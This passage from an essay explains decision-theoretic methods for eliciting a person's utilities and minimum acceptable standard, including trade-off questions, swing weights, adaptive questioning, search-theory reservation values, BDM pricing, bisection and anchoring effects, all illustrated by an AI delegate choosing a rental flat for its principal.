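Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method to avoid this mistake. It compares two gambles on the same event, and nobody needs to know how likely the event is. Suppose her rent depends on whether the council approves a new tram line:

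| | Rent if the council approves | Rent if it refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Lease 2 | ? | $1,600 |

The question is "What rent in the empty cell would make the two leases equally good?" Lease 2 is $100 worse if the council refuses, so it has to be better if the council approves. Say she answers $1,850. The interviewer puts $1,850 in place of the $2,000 and asks again, and this time she says $1,680. If q is the weight she gives to approval, her two answers mean

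q·[u($1,850) − u($2,000)] = (1 − q)·[u($1,500) − u($1,600)]

q·[u($1,680) − u($1,850)] = (1 − q)·[u($1,500) − u($1,600)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so the two steps are equal in utility, whatever q is. If she continues with $1,480, $1,250 and $1,000, the range splits into five steps of 0.2 in utility. The steps get wider in dollars as the rent falls, so she cares more about the first $100 off than about the last.

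q only has to be above zero and stay the same from question to question, so the method remains valid under prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities. However, it takes more questions, each question is harder, and each answer is used in the next question. In an experiment about years of life after an operation, Wakker and Deneffe had to drop nine of 54 people because their answers were missing or contradictory, and four more because no number of years would have balanced the options in the last question. The three gamble formats also gave different utilities for the same people. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues later extended the method in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* to measure how much more people mind losses than they enjoy gains.

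Certainty equivalents suit money and other quantities that the interviewer can adjust smoothly. Standard gambles suit outcomes that differ in kind, and the trade-off method suits a patient person who is uneasy with percentages. The flat hunter's delegate may need none of these methods to rank flats, since it will know each flat's rent and commute before it signs. The Government Analysis Function reserves the term "value function" for preferences under certainty like these, which don't reflect attitudes to risk. Those attitudes matter when the delegate considers refusing a flat, because it doesn't know what will come next.

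### Swing weights

So far the questions have measured one attribute, or one whole flat, at a time. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), measures the attributes separately and then combines them. In the simplest case it adds them up:

U(x) = w₁·v₁(x) + w₂·v₂(x) + …

As before, each v runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and the weights add up to 1. To find the weights, the interviewer asks about swings from worst to best: "Imagine a flat at $2,000 with a 60-minute commute. You can cut the rent to $1,000 or cut the commute to 10 minutes. Which would you choose? Call that improvement 100. How many points is the other one worth?" If sᵢ is the score for attribute i, its weight is its share of the total:

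wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Suppose the flat hunter picks the rent and gives the commute 67. The weights are then 100/167 and 67/167, or about 0.6 and 0.4. Flat A has a rent value of 0.8 and a commute value of 0.2, so its utility is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If she had scored both swings at 100, the weights would be equal, as in the original example.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Utility if she scores rent 100, commute 67 | Utility if she scores both 100 |
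| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1,200 | 50 min | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| B | $1,700 | 15 min | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| C | $1,400 | 40 min | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Changing one answer moves A from first place to joint last. With a bar of 0.55, it also makes B the only acceptable flat instead of A. A much smaller change would also swap A and B, which happens when the commute score passes about 71. I doubt many people could say whether a shorter commute is worth 67 points to them or 72.

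It is easier to see what is at stake in dollars. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a minute off the commute is worth about $13 a month to her, and at equal weights it is worth $20. Flat B costs $500 more than A and saves 35 minutes, or about $14.30 a minute. The interviewer can ask about this rate directly, in what researchers call a matching question: "B is $1,700 with a 15-minute commute. How cheap would a flat with a 50-minute commute have to be to be just as good?" Her answer equates a difference in rent value with a difference in commute value:

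w(rent) × difference in rent value = w(commute) × difference in commute value

If she says $1,230, then 0.47 × w(rent) = 0.70 × w(commute), so the rent weight is about 0.6, which matches her swing scores.

An attribute's weight only makes sense together with a range, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to ask simply how important each attribute is. The Government Analysis Function rejects this question because people may give safety a very high weight even when the options barely differ in safety. If the delegate redraws the scales to fit the three flats, so that rent runs from $1,200 to $1,700 and commute from 15 to 50 minutes, her rent weight drops from 0.6 to 0.52 even though her preferences haven't changed. A delegate that used 0.52 with the original scales would wrongly put B first, at 0.59 against 0.51 for A.

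Swing weighting suits a delegate that will assess flats nobody has seen yet, because the weights apply to any flat within the ranges. But it assumes that adding up the values of a flat's features gives its overall value.

### When the values can be added

With three or more attributes, the main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that how much of one attribute she would give up for another does not depend on the level of a third.

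Suppose flat G costs $1,500 a month with a 20-minute commute, and flat H costs $1,300 with a 40-minute commute. If neither has a study, she prefers G, because saving 20 minutes on each trip is worth more to her than $200 a month. If both have a study, she prefers H, because she would work from home three days a week and make fewer trips. No additive utility can represent both preferences, because it would add the same amount to each flat for the study, which can't change which flat ranks higher.

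The Government Analysis Function says that the phrase "it depends" signals this problem in an interview, and that redefining the attributes is usually simpler than using a more complicated formula. Here the delegate could replace minutes per trip with hours of travel per week. The study then reduces those hours, and the flat hunter may well have a steady price for each one.

When rent and commute are the only attributes, the interviewer just has to check that a shorter commute is worth as much to her in a cheap flat as in an expensive one.

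Gambles need a stricter condition, additive independence. Keeney and Raiffa's test compares two coin tosses. One gives her either the best rent and the best commute or the worst of both. The other gives her either the best rent with the worst commute or the reverse. Under an additive utility both tosses are worth exactly 0.5, whatever the weights. She may well prefer the second, which never leaves her with an expensive flat an hour from work. If her attitude to gambles on rent doesn't depend on the commute, and vice versa, a formula with one extra term can represent this:

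U = k₁·v₁ + k₂·v₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·v₁·v₂

With k₁ = 0.7 and k₂ = 0.6, for example, the first toss is worth 0.5 and the second 0.65.

When attributes interact only within groups, we can also add up a value for each group. Chajewska and colleagues describe a prenatal testing decision with 108 possible outcomes, where this sum needs only 27 numbers.

### Repeated choices

Some people dislike putting numbers on their preferences. They can still answer "Would you rather have A or B?" many times over for different pairs. A random utility model turns the choices into numbers by treating each one as a comparison of utilities plus some random error. In the most common version, the probability that she picks A is

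P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[U(A) − U(B)]))

where β is the same measure of reliability as in the noisy rationality formula. The Bradley-Terry model, which also ranks sports teams from their results, is the same formula in another notation. It gives each option a strength s = exp(βU), so that A wins with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Turned around, the formula gives the utility gap from the share of choices:

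U(A) − U(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B) / β

If she takes the cheaper flat in 12 of 20 pairs much like A and B, the logarithm of 12/8 is about 0.4, so the gap is 0.04 if β is 10 and 0.02 if β is 20. Adding pairs with different trade-offs can make it possible to estimate the gap and β separately, provided the weights add up to 1. A computer searches for the weights and the β that make all her answers most probable.

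The model assumes that her errors are independent and that equal gaps in utility make errors equally likely. If she makes no errors, the best-fitting β is infinite and her answers only narrow the range of possible weights. For instance, if she chooses A over B, her rent weight must be above 0.583. Comparisons between flats can't locate her bar, because adding 0.1 to every utility would leave every choice probability unchanged.

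A choice between two options is easy to make but gives at most one bit of information. *Reducing Sample Size Requirements by Extending Discrete Choice Experiments to Indifference Elicitation* found on synthetic data that asking for points of indifference cut the uncertainty about a value function by a factor of about three, or the necessary sample by a factor of about ten. Each such question takes more time and effort, though only about 15% more in a survey of 83 roofing professionals that Burnat (2026) cites in *QUIVER*. Burnat's program picks whichever type of question is expected to give more information for the effort. With simulated decision-makers, it used choices for 80% of its questions on an easy problem and 65% on a hard one.

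In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) gave 80 business students the known values of a ski-holiday company and asked them to apply those values through ratings, choices and matching. The students found ratings quick and choices the most realistic, while matching was slow and led them to give too much weight to whichever attribute they were adjusting. For a ten-minute interview about flats, it is probably best to use swing scores for a first estimate of the weights, followed by a few choices between realistic pairs, which can test that estimate where a small error would matter.

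### Choosing the next question

Adaptive elicitation automates that last step by using the answers so far to pick the next question. Chajewska and colleagues start with a prior, estimated from earlier patients, that assigns a probability to each utility function the person might have. They then find the best decision on current information, ask the most valuable question and update on the answer, repeating these steps until the expected loss from stopping is small enough.

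Suppose A, B and C are all open today. Based on earlier clients, the delegate thinks the flat hunter's rent weight is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, each with probability 1/3. The average weight is 0.6, so A is the best choice for now, with an expected utility of 0.56.

One candidate question is "Would you rather have A or B?" A truthful answer is B if her weight is 0.5 and A otherwise. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, allows for wrong answers by giving each type of question an error rate, which in this example is 10%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each weight by the probability of her answer given that weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

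P(w | answer) = P(answer | w)·P(w) / P(answer)

| Rent weight | Best flat | Probability before | After she says A | After she says B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | B | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | A | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

She will say A with probability 0.63. The delegate would then take A, with an expected utility of 0.585. With probability 0.37 she will say B, and the delegate would take B, at 0.584. The expected value of information is the average utility after the answer minus the best utility available now:

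EVOI = 0.63 × 0.585 + 0.37 × 0.584 − 0.56 ≈ 0.025

At a rent weight of 0.6, that is worth about $40 a month to her, which seems a good return on one question.

Another candidate is "Would you accept ten more minutes of commuting to save $100 a month?" A truthful answer is yes only if her weight is above 0.67. The same calculation gives this question a value of 0.019. Both questions separate one of the three weights from the other two with the same error rate, so the delegate would learn the same amount about her weights from either. The first is more valuable because it separates them at the point where the best flat changes. Similarly, Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable standard gamble question always lies at a point where two strategies are equally good, so a program needs to check only a short list of candidates.

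The stopping rule depends on how much the delegate expects to lose by deciding now. Before the question, taking A would lose 0.10 if her weight is 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.033. The expected loss falls to 0.005 if she says A and to 0.015 if she says B. With a threshold of 0.01, the delegate signs for A if she says A and asks another question if she says B.

Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests. It needed an average of two to four questions with a loose threshold and six to nine with a strict one, depending on the mother's age, although one case took 16. The average loss was at most 0.04 with the loose threshold and 0.015 with the strict one. Most of the questions were far from the women's points of indifference, which makes them easier to answer. But the answers came from the database,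 so the test didn't include the fatigue or contradictory answers that can occur in a live interview.

The method looks only one question ahead. In Boutilier's example of how this can fail, a user likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six, but which two is unknown. A safe option is worth about 0.75. Each risky option leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and is worth about 0.95 if the user likes both. After one helpful answer, two pairs are still possible and the best risky option is worth about 0.73, slightly less than the safe one. No single question can change the decision, so a one-step method gives every question a value of zero and takes the safe option without asking anything, even though two or three questions together would have been well worth asking.

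Boutilier therefore treats the whole interview as a planning problem, in which every question carries a penalty and the system can stop asking and make a decision at any point. The system does its planning before the interview, which took over three hours for a problem with only four outcomes. It can then choose each question in a fraction of a second. The approximations were so rough that the program sometimes repeated the same cycle of questions or asked nonsensical ones.

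### Recent methods

In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues avoid an explicit probability distribution over utilities by training neural networks on records of past sessions. The networks use the conversation so far to predict how a user will answer a given question and how much the user will like the final recommendation. The EVOI formula needs only these two predictions. The system can also search several questions ahead, which addresses the problem in Boutilier's example. In tests with films and music, it did at least as well as the explicit approach and usually ran faster, but the users were simulated. To use this method, a letting agent would need records of many past interviews, including how satisfied each client was with the flat.

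Other methods avoid the prior by keeping the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses such a set to choose pairs of lotteries. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) chooses pairs of products and assumes that people answer without error, so one wrong answer could permanently rule out the person's true utility function. Wang and Boutilier pick questions that reduce the largest loss any remaining utility function would imply. These methods suit a delegate with no earlier clients to learn from.

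The flat hunter's delegate also doesn't know which flats will come up, so EVOI for A, B and C may be a poor guide to what it should ask about next month's offers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) can score a question by how much the answer would reveal about the pattern behind all of a new user's preferences. *VISTA* (2026), a system for adapting language models to their users, scores questions by how much they would help predict the user's answers to a set of target questions, and stops asking at a different point for each user. For the delegate, the targets could be choices between typical flats from last year's listings.

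An informative question also provides no information if the person skips it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore includes the probability of a response in a question's expected information. It estimates the preferences of groups, but a tired principal may also skip questions at the end of an interview.

Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that people adapt to the task with each additional question, and increasingly decide in ways specific to it. Her fifteenth choice between two hypothetical flats may then reveal more about how she handles hypothetical pairs than about where she wants to live. A stopping rule based only on the remaining uncertainty about her weights doesn't account for this, and would make the interview too long.

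## Finding the point at which a person would say yes

A delegate that knew the flat hunter's utility for every flat in the city would still need to know her minimum standard to decide which ones to accept. If she ranks ten flats from best to worst, that standard could lie in any of eleven places: above the best, so that she refuses them all, below the worst, so that she accepts them all, or in one of the nine gaps between them.

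Knowing how strongly she prefers each flat to the next doesn't help. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so for any positive λ and any μ, the scale λU + μ describes the same preferences as U. The bar has to move with the scale:

U(x) ≥ b if and only if λ·U(x) + μ ≥ λ·b + μ

Teh and Goldberg (2026) point out in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* that a person's yes-or-no answers reveal which options she accepts, but never her utility and her minimum standard separately. Saying that a flat exceeds her minimum standard by 0.1 is meaningless until someone has fixed the scale.

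With a rent weight of 0.6 and a bar of 0.55, the delegate accepts only flat A, which has a utility of 0.56. If the delegate then rescales the utilities to fit these three flats, A's utility becomes 0.52, and the bar should move to 0.50. If the delegate left the bar at 0.55, it would reject all three flats even though her preferences haven't changed.

Recording the bar as a flat is safer, for example "$1,350 with a 40-minute commute is only just good enough". That flat has a utility of 0.55 on the old scale and 0.50 on the new one. If the delegate later learns that her weights are equal, the bar moves to 0.525 and she doesn't have to answer the question again. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) similarly sets the bar of its simulated users at the utility of the best plan that meets their first request, minus a tolerance of 0.05. This guarantees that at least one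 plan is acceptable, whereas a real flat hunter may have no acceptable flat to choose.

### Supply, waiting and the fallback

Two people with identical tastes can be right to have different bars. Suppose that offers arrive one at a time, that their utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that each further offer costs the flat hunter c in utility, in hotel bills or lost evenings. If she already has an offer worth x, another one helps only if it is better than x, so she can expect to gain

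∫ₓ¹ (u − x) du = (1 − x)² / 2

She should stop once this gain is no larger than c. The bar is where the two are equal:

b = 1 − √(2c)

The economist John McCall analysed this kind of rule for job seekers in 1970, and Martin Weitzman generalised it in 1979. At c = 0.02 the bar is 0.80, and at c = 0.10 it is about 0.55. With a rent weight of 0.6, a utility of 0.02 is worth $33 a month to her, or $400 over a year's lease, and a utility of 0.10 is worth $2,000 over the same lease. So the bar of 0.55 in the running example suits someone who is paying for a hotel while she looks. If she could stay with a friend for almost nothing, she should set a much higher bar.

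In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus apply the same reasoning to someone shopping for a television. Prices are normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to another store costs 15. The buyer should stop at any price up to 789, because at that price one more visit would save 15 on average, which is no more than it costs. This limit is the same however many stores are left, because the buyer can always return to the cheapest store so far, so if one more visit isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later either.

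The flat hunter can't return to a flat she has refused. The formula still holds if her search can go on indefinitely, but if she has a deadline, her bar should fall as the offers run out. Let V(n) be what she can expect from searching when n offers are still to come, and let V(0) be her fallback, meaning whatever happens if she finds nothing. Then

V(n) = (1 + V(n−1)²) / 2 − c

and she should accept today's offer if it is worth at least V(n). With c = 0.02, this gives:

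| Offers still to come after this one | Bar if her fallback is worth 0 | Bar if her fallback is worth 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The fallback has little effect on the bar early in the search but determines it at the end. In *From Preference to Reciprocity*, Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026) simulate people looking for a spouse and build a fallback into each person's bar. A single person's bar is a fixed reservation utility, and the bar for someone in a relationship is the higher of that and the utility of their current partner. Similarly, if the flat hunter's current landlord offers to renew a lease worth 0.6 to her, the delegate should never sign one worth less.

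The bar also depends on which flats are available. In a search without a deadline and with c = 0.02, it drops from 0.80 to 0.62 if the best flats on the market are worth 0.8 to her instead of 1.

An interview that covers only her tastes misses all of this. The delegate can ask her what she loses by waiting and where she would sleep if nothing turned up, since she knows both. It probably has more information about supply than she does, or than Simon's house seller did, because it can look at last year's listings. It can therefore at least estimate the right minimum standard. I would still have it check the result by describing to her a flat it is about to turn down, since its estimate of the market may be wrong and she may have forgotten to mention something.

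### Limits that the market doesn't move

Some limits don't come from a calculation about waiting. She may refuse any flat that doesn't allow her dog, or any landlord who evicts families to raise the rent. If flats became scarce, her bar on utility would fall, but these limits would stay where they are. The simulated users in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* have a deal-breaker of this kind, a condition in their first request that a plan must meet whatever its utility. The delegate's rule then has two parts:

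accept x if and only if x breaks none of her limits and U(x) ≥ b

A very heavy weight on dogs would not have the same effect, because a low enough rent could still outweigh it. Moral limits are also easy to miss in an interview about how good each flat would be for her. A flat with a ruthless landlord may be warm, cheap and close to work, and she might enjoy living there if she could forget who owned it.

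People also say "deal-breaker" when they only mean that something matters a lot. The delegate can test this by asking, "It is your last day, and this is the only flat left. Would you still refuse it?" If she would take it, the feature belongs in her utility. If she would still refuse, the delegate should check for the feature before calculating anything. Her answer is hypothetical, though, and people may refuse a flat in an interview that they would accept on the last day of a lease.

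### Naming a price

The quickest way to find the bar is to ask for it in a unit she uses, for example, "What is the most you would pay for a flat with a 40-minute commute?" If she says $1,350, that answer sets the bar for every combination of rent and commute, provided the weights are right. The interviews for Project Deal asked for prices directly.

However, she might deliberately name a lower figure, such as $1,200, because clients often suspect that an agent will spend whatever they admit to having. Economists avoid this problem with a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. A buyer states the most she would pay for an item, and then a price is drawn at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the item at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

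Say the item is worth v to her, and she states s. Stating more than v changes the outcome only when the price falls between v and s, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. Stating less than v changes the outcome only when the price falls between the two, and then she misses a bargain. So she can't do better than stating v. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, explained the selling version to participants using the example of an item worth $500 to its owner. An owner who demands $600 fails to sell when the random price is $530, and one who demands $400 may have to sell for $420.

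Fudenberg and colleagues note that the procedure guarantees truthful answers from people who are neutral about risk but not from people in general, and many people are not neutral even when the stakes are small. It is also unfamiliar, so researchers have to explain it carefully. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a variant to ask participants what they would pay for a weekly subscription to an AI assistant. It replaced the random price with the cost of providing the service, which bids could not affect. Participants read a plain explanation of why bidding too high or too low would hurt them, then took two comprehension checks. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had people name the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. After each answer, the researchers asked whether the person would listen for 5 cents less or 5 cents more. Anyone whose replies didn't fit the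 stated price had to reconsider it, a check that a delegate could easily copy.

Although nobody would let chance set the rent on a real lease, the delegate's task has much the same structure when landlords don't haggle. The landlord sets the rent, and the renter's maximum only determines whether the delegate signs. If the delegate promises not to show her figure to any landlord or treat it as a target, she has no reason to understate it. But she does once the delegate bargains for her, because it might settle for her maximum too quickly.

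### Yes-or-no questions

Many people find "Would you take this flat?" easier to answer than "What is your limit?" If the delegate already has her ranking of ten flats, it can find her minimum standard by bisection. It asks about a flat near the middle, moves to the worse half if she would take it and to the better half if she wouldn't, and repeats. Four questions are always enough, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 cases and her minimum standard can fall in only 11 places in the ranking.

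With a fixed commute of 40 minutes, the same procedure works on rent:

| Rent in the question | Her answer | Her limit must be between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,500 | No | $1,000 and $1,500 |
| $1,250 | Yes | $1,250 and $1,500 |
| $1,375 | No | $1,250 and $1,375 |
| $1,310 | Yes | $1,310 and $1,375 |

If the delegate repeats this for a 20-minute commute and finds a limit of about $1,620, it can also check her weights. She would pay $270 more to save 20 minutes, or $13.50 a minute, which is close to the $13 that her swing scores implied.

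Bisection never repeats a question, so it can't correct a wrong answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise that to 89%, but it would take up to twelve questions, and someone who remembers her first answer will probably repeat it.

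The 66% makes the method look worse than it is, because people rarely make mistakes about flats far from their bar. In the noisy rationality model with β = 10, she gives the right answer 95% of the time for a flat 0.3 away from her bar. Mistakes close to the bar are more common but have little effect. If she wrongly accepts the flat just below it and answers everything else correctly, the delegate places her bar one flat too low.

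A bigger problem is that refusing a flat means going on looking, and her answer depends on what she imagines that would involve, such as a dozen viewings next week or a night in a hostel. The delegate should therefore include the circumstances in the question: "Your lease ends in three weeks, and I expect two more offers before then. Would you take this one?"

### Questions about lotteries

Bisection finds her bar only if the delegate already has a ranking or a utility function. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows how to learn everything relevant from yes-or-no answers alone, if the questions can involve chance. For example, the delegate might ask, "An agency will give you flat A with probability 0.75 and flat C otherwise. Would you sign now?" In the paper's model, she says yes exactly when the lottery's expected utility reaches her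 bar.

The procedure starts with a question about each of the m options on its own. If the person accepts all of them or refuses all of them, it stops, because she would then accept or refuse every lottery over them. Otherwise, it combines an option she refuses with one she accepts in a lottery, and uses bisection to find the turning point, which is the smallest chance of the accepted option at which she says yes. It needs m − 1 turning points.

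In the running example, she accepts A and refuses B and C. Mixing C with A gives a turning point of 0.75, and mixing B with A gives 0.5. If we set C at 0 and the bar at 1, the first answer puts A at 1/0.75, or 1.33. The second puts B halfway to the bar from the other side:

0.5 × U(B) + 0.5 × 1.33 = 1, so U(B) = 0.67

The delegate has learned that A is as far above her minimum standard as B is below it, though she never gave a number. It can't learn that A's utility is 0.56, because that figure depends on the choice of scale.

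The number of questions grows in proportion to m·log(1/ε), where ε is the model's step size for utilities and bars. Ten flats and steps of 0.01 require well over a hundred questions. Choo and colleagues also prove that even for one person, the number must grow at least in proportion to m in the worst case. A good guess at an acceptable lottery reduces the number of questions, since the search for each turning point can start close to the answer. The delegate could get such a guess from her swing scores.

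The results assume that the person values lotteries at their expected utility, that her utilities and minimum standard lie on a known grid, and that she never answers wrongly. All three assumptions are doubtful for a tired person on the phone. People who distort probabilities in gambles, as Wakker and Deneffe worried, would switch their answers at points that misplace their minimum standard. For a single principal, I think the procedure is more useful as a proof of what yes-or-no answers can reveal than as an interview script.

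Choo and colleagues mainly studied groups, such as the safety, legal and user representatives who must all approve an AI system before its release. In one of their examples, three people each refuse at least one of three options, and no option is acceptable to everyone, but all three people accept a lottery over the options with probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Their basic algorithm proposes a lottery and works out a person's bar only when that person refuses it. For n people, it needs on the order of n² + nm·log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. A randomised version usually needs to learn only a small share of the bars when n is very large compared with m.

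A developer can send 60% of its users' requests to one version of a system, so people experience the average over a lottery. But three friends looking for a home together will live in one flat, and one of them may end up in one she would have refused outright.

When no lottery satisfies everyone, Teh and Goldberg look for the one that the fewest people would refuse, and show that asking a random sample can be enough to approximate it well. But with three or more options, a deterministic method that consults only a fixed number of people cannot guarantee anything to the rest. This limit applies to a delegate that interviews one member of a household and signs for all of them.

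### Flats she has accepted before

The delegate can also start from something she already found acceptable. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues do this in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* for machines that learn a task from human or artificial demonstrations. They assume only that each demonstration met the demonstrator's own standard, which may change from one attempt to the next, whereas most such methods assume that the demonstrator was close to optimal. If the machine does at least as well as the demonstration on every cost that matters, its behaviour is acceptable too, and nobody has to know the standard or how the demonstrator weighs the costs.

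Say the flat hunter chose her last flat at $1,450 with a 35-minute commute. A new flat at $1,400 with a 30-minute commute is better on both counts, so it passes at any weights. Shah and colleagues measure how far an option falls short of this guarantee with a quantity they call subdominance:

subdominance = Σₖ max(0, αₖ·[fₖ(new) − fₖ(old)] + 1)

Here fₖ is the k-th cost, and 1/αₖ is the margin by which the new option should beat the old one on that cost. With margins of $50 and 5 minutes, the new flat scores 0. Flat C, at $1,400 and 40 minutes, scores 0 for rent and 2 for commute. This means we can't tell from her old flat whether she would accept or refuse C. We can't tell for A or B either, since each is better on one cost and worse on the other.

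Shah and colleagues trained their method on five simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, with 100 demonstrations each. In the landing task, the versions that practised in the simulator produced guaranteed-acceptable behaviour 1.0 to 2.2 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did. The five rival methods almost never produced it in that task, although one did better on two other tasks and another on a third. People supplied demonstrations for only one experiment. The researchers judged acceptability from the costs and did not ask anyone whether they were satisfied.

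For the flat hunter, the main weakness of this method is that her old flat shows what she accepted in another city, perhaps when a lease was about to run out. It may also have been far above her minimum standard. The delegate can therefore use the method to approve some flats without asking her, but not to decide which ones to refuse.

Past choices can locate a bar more directly if they include refusals or show where someone stopped. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning*, recorded 41 people playing the television game at least 20 times each. The average price in a sample of 50 purchases was 767, and using that as everyone's bar predicted whether they would stop almost as accurately as a model trained on nearly 5,000 decisions. With samples of only ten purchases, the worst result was 81.9% correct, only slightly better than the 78.6% achieved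 by always predicting "continue". For some decisions, such as renting a flat, few people have even ten past choices to learn from.

### Anchors

The answer to any of these questions may depend on a number she has just heard. Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some students would actually have to buy a product based on one of their answers. Students with above-median numbers stated prices 57% to 107% higher than the rest. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

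Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The arbitrary number had changed their limits but barely changed the order within each category. A delegate that checked only whether her rankings were consistent would miss an effect like this.

Later experiments mostly found much smaller effects. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the procedure with students in a laboratory, using similar products. In the original study, the correlations between the random number and the stated price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In the replication, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 for selling prices and were close to zero for buying prices. The random number had no effect on how students valued lotteries. The setting and some of the products differed, so the replication doesn't prove the original finding was a fluke, but an effect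 that disappears so easily can't be very general.

Maniadis and others' meta-analysis of 53 studies found that anchoring had a moderate effect on buying and selling prices, smaller than in the early reports. The effect was stronger when the anchor wasn't random and weaker when people were selling. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers anchoring in general, found a large effect even after allowing for publication bias, but also evidence that random numbers had a smaller effect or none. It links incentives to weaker anchoring, whereas Maniadis and others found that paying people made no discernible difference. FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing* lists a failed replication from 2025, with an estimated effect of 3.4% and a confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%.

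The flat hunter's delegate is unlikely to mention her social security number, but it might say that most of its clients pay about $1,600. Brzozowicz (2020), in *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks*, tested several anchors on the price of a cosmetic product and found that only the real price of a similar product had an effect. The first question in a bisection could also act as an anchor, since "Would you take it at $1,500?" has the same form as the question Ariely and colleagues used.

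A small shift in her limit can change which flats the delegate accepts. Her limit for a 40-minute commute is $1,350, at which the delegate accepts only A. At $1,400, it would accept all three flats. An effect of 3.4% would raise her limit by $46, enough for the delegate to accept B as well.

Not every such shift is a mistake, though. If she learns that similar flats cost $1,600, she knows more about supply, and her limit ought to move. The delegate can partly separate reasonable shifts from mistaken ones by asking for her limit before it mentions any prices, then describing the market and asking again. If her limit moves, she can say why. The delegate could also start the bisection at a high rent for one commute and a low rent for another, then check whether the two limits fit the same weights.

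### Buying and selling

A stated limit also depends on whether the person imagines getting something or giving it up. People often demand more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it, as the students who owned mugs did. One explanation is that people feel the loss of an item more strongly than the gain. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap between the two prices came from misunderstandings of the pricing procedure. They found no significant gap for mugs after giving participants thorough instructions and paid practice.

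Fudenberg and colleagues used part of Plott and Zeiler's explanation in their anchoring experiments, and reported a possible gap between selling and buying prices of only 20% to 30%. The gap in their averages looks larger. Students asked for an average of $45 to sell the cordless keyboard and offered $31.50 to buy it, and the selling price for the chocolates was twice the buying price. The comparison is rough because sellers and buyers took part in separate sessions eight months apart. Good instructions may shrink the gap, but I wouldn't rely on them to remove it in a ten-minute interview.

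The delegate can ask about the same flat in two ways. It can ask "Would you take this flat?", which makes her a buyer, or it can say "I have reserved this flat for you. Would you give it up and keep looking?", which makes her something like a seller. If the gap is real, the second wording will lead her to hold on to flats she wouldn't have chosen. The first wording fits the decision the delegate has to make. The second is natural when it asks about renewing her present lease, because declining would mean giving up her home.

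### Aspirations that adapt

The economist Reinhard Selten thought that people often have no overall utility to set a minimum for. In his aspiration adaptation theory, which dates from the early 1960s, a person has several goals that she can't put on a common scale. She ranks them by urgency and has an aspiration level for each, a value that would satisfy her. She raises the most urgent aspiration first if she can do better, and lowers one if she can't satisfy them all, which Selten called a retreat. For example, someone who can't find a large home in a good area may settle for a smaller one there.

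Rosenfeld and Kraus tested parts of this theory on the television game, where money provides a common scale. In their first study, 53 people tried the game and then wrote down their strategy, and five judges classified the strategies. On average, the judges classified about 28 as a price limit with a retreat, such as buying at once below some price and otherwise visiting a set number of stores and taking the cheapest. About 12 people went only by the number of stores and 8 only by price. Nobody described the optimal rule of stopping at 789, though a few came close with limits such as 800.

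The second study used recorded choices instead of descriptions, and a learning program looked for the rule behind each person's purchases. The rule combined price and number of stores for 30 of the 41 people. Recorded choices are better evidence because they don't depend on what people say about themselves. The result supports the idea that people lower their demands after a disappointing search, but not Selten's stronger claim that they lack a common scale.

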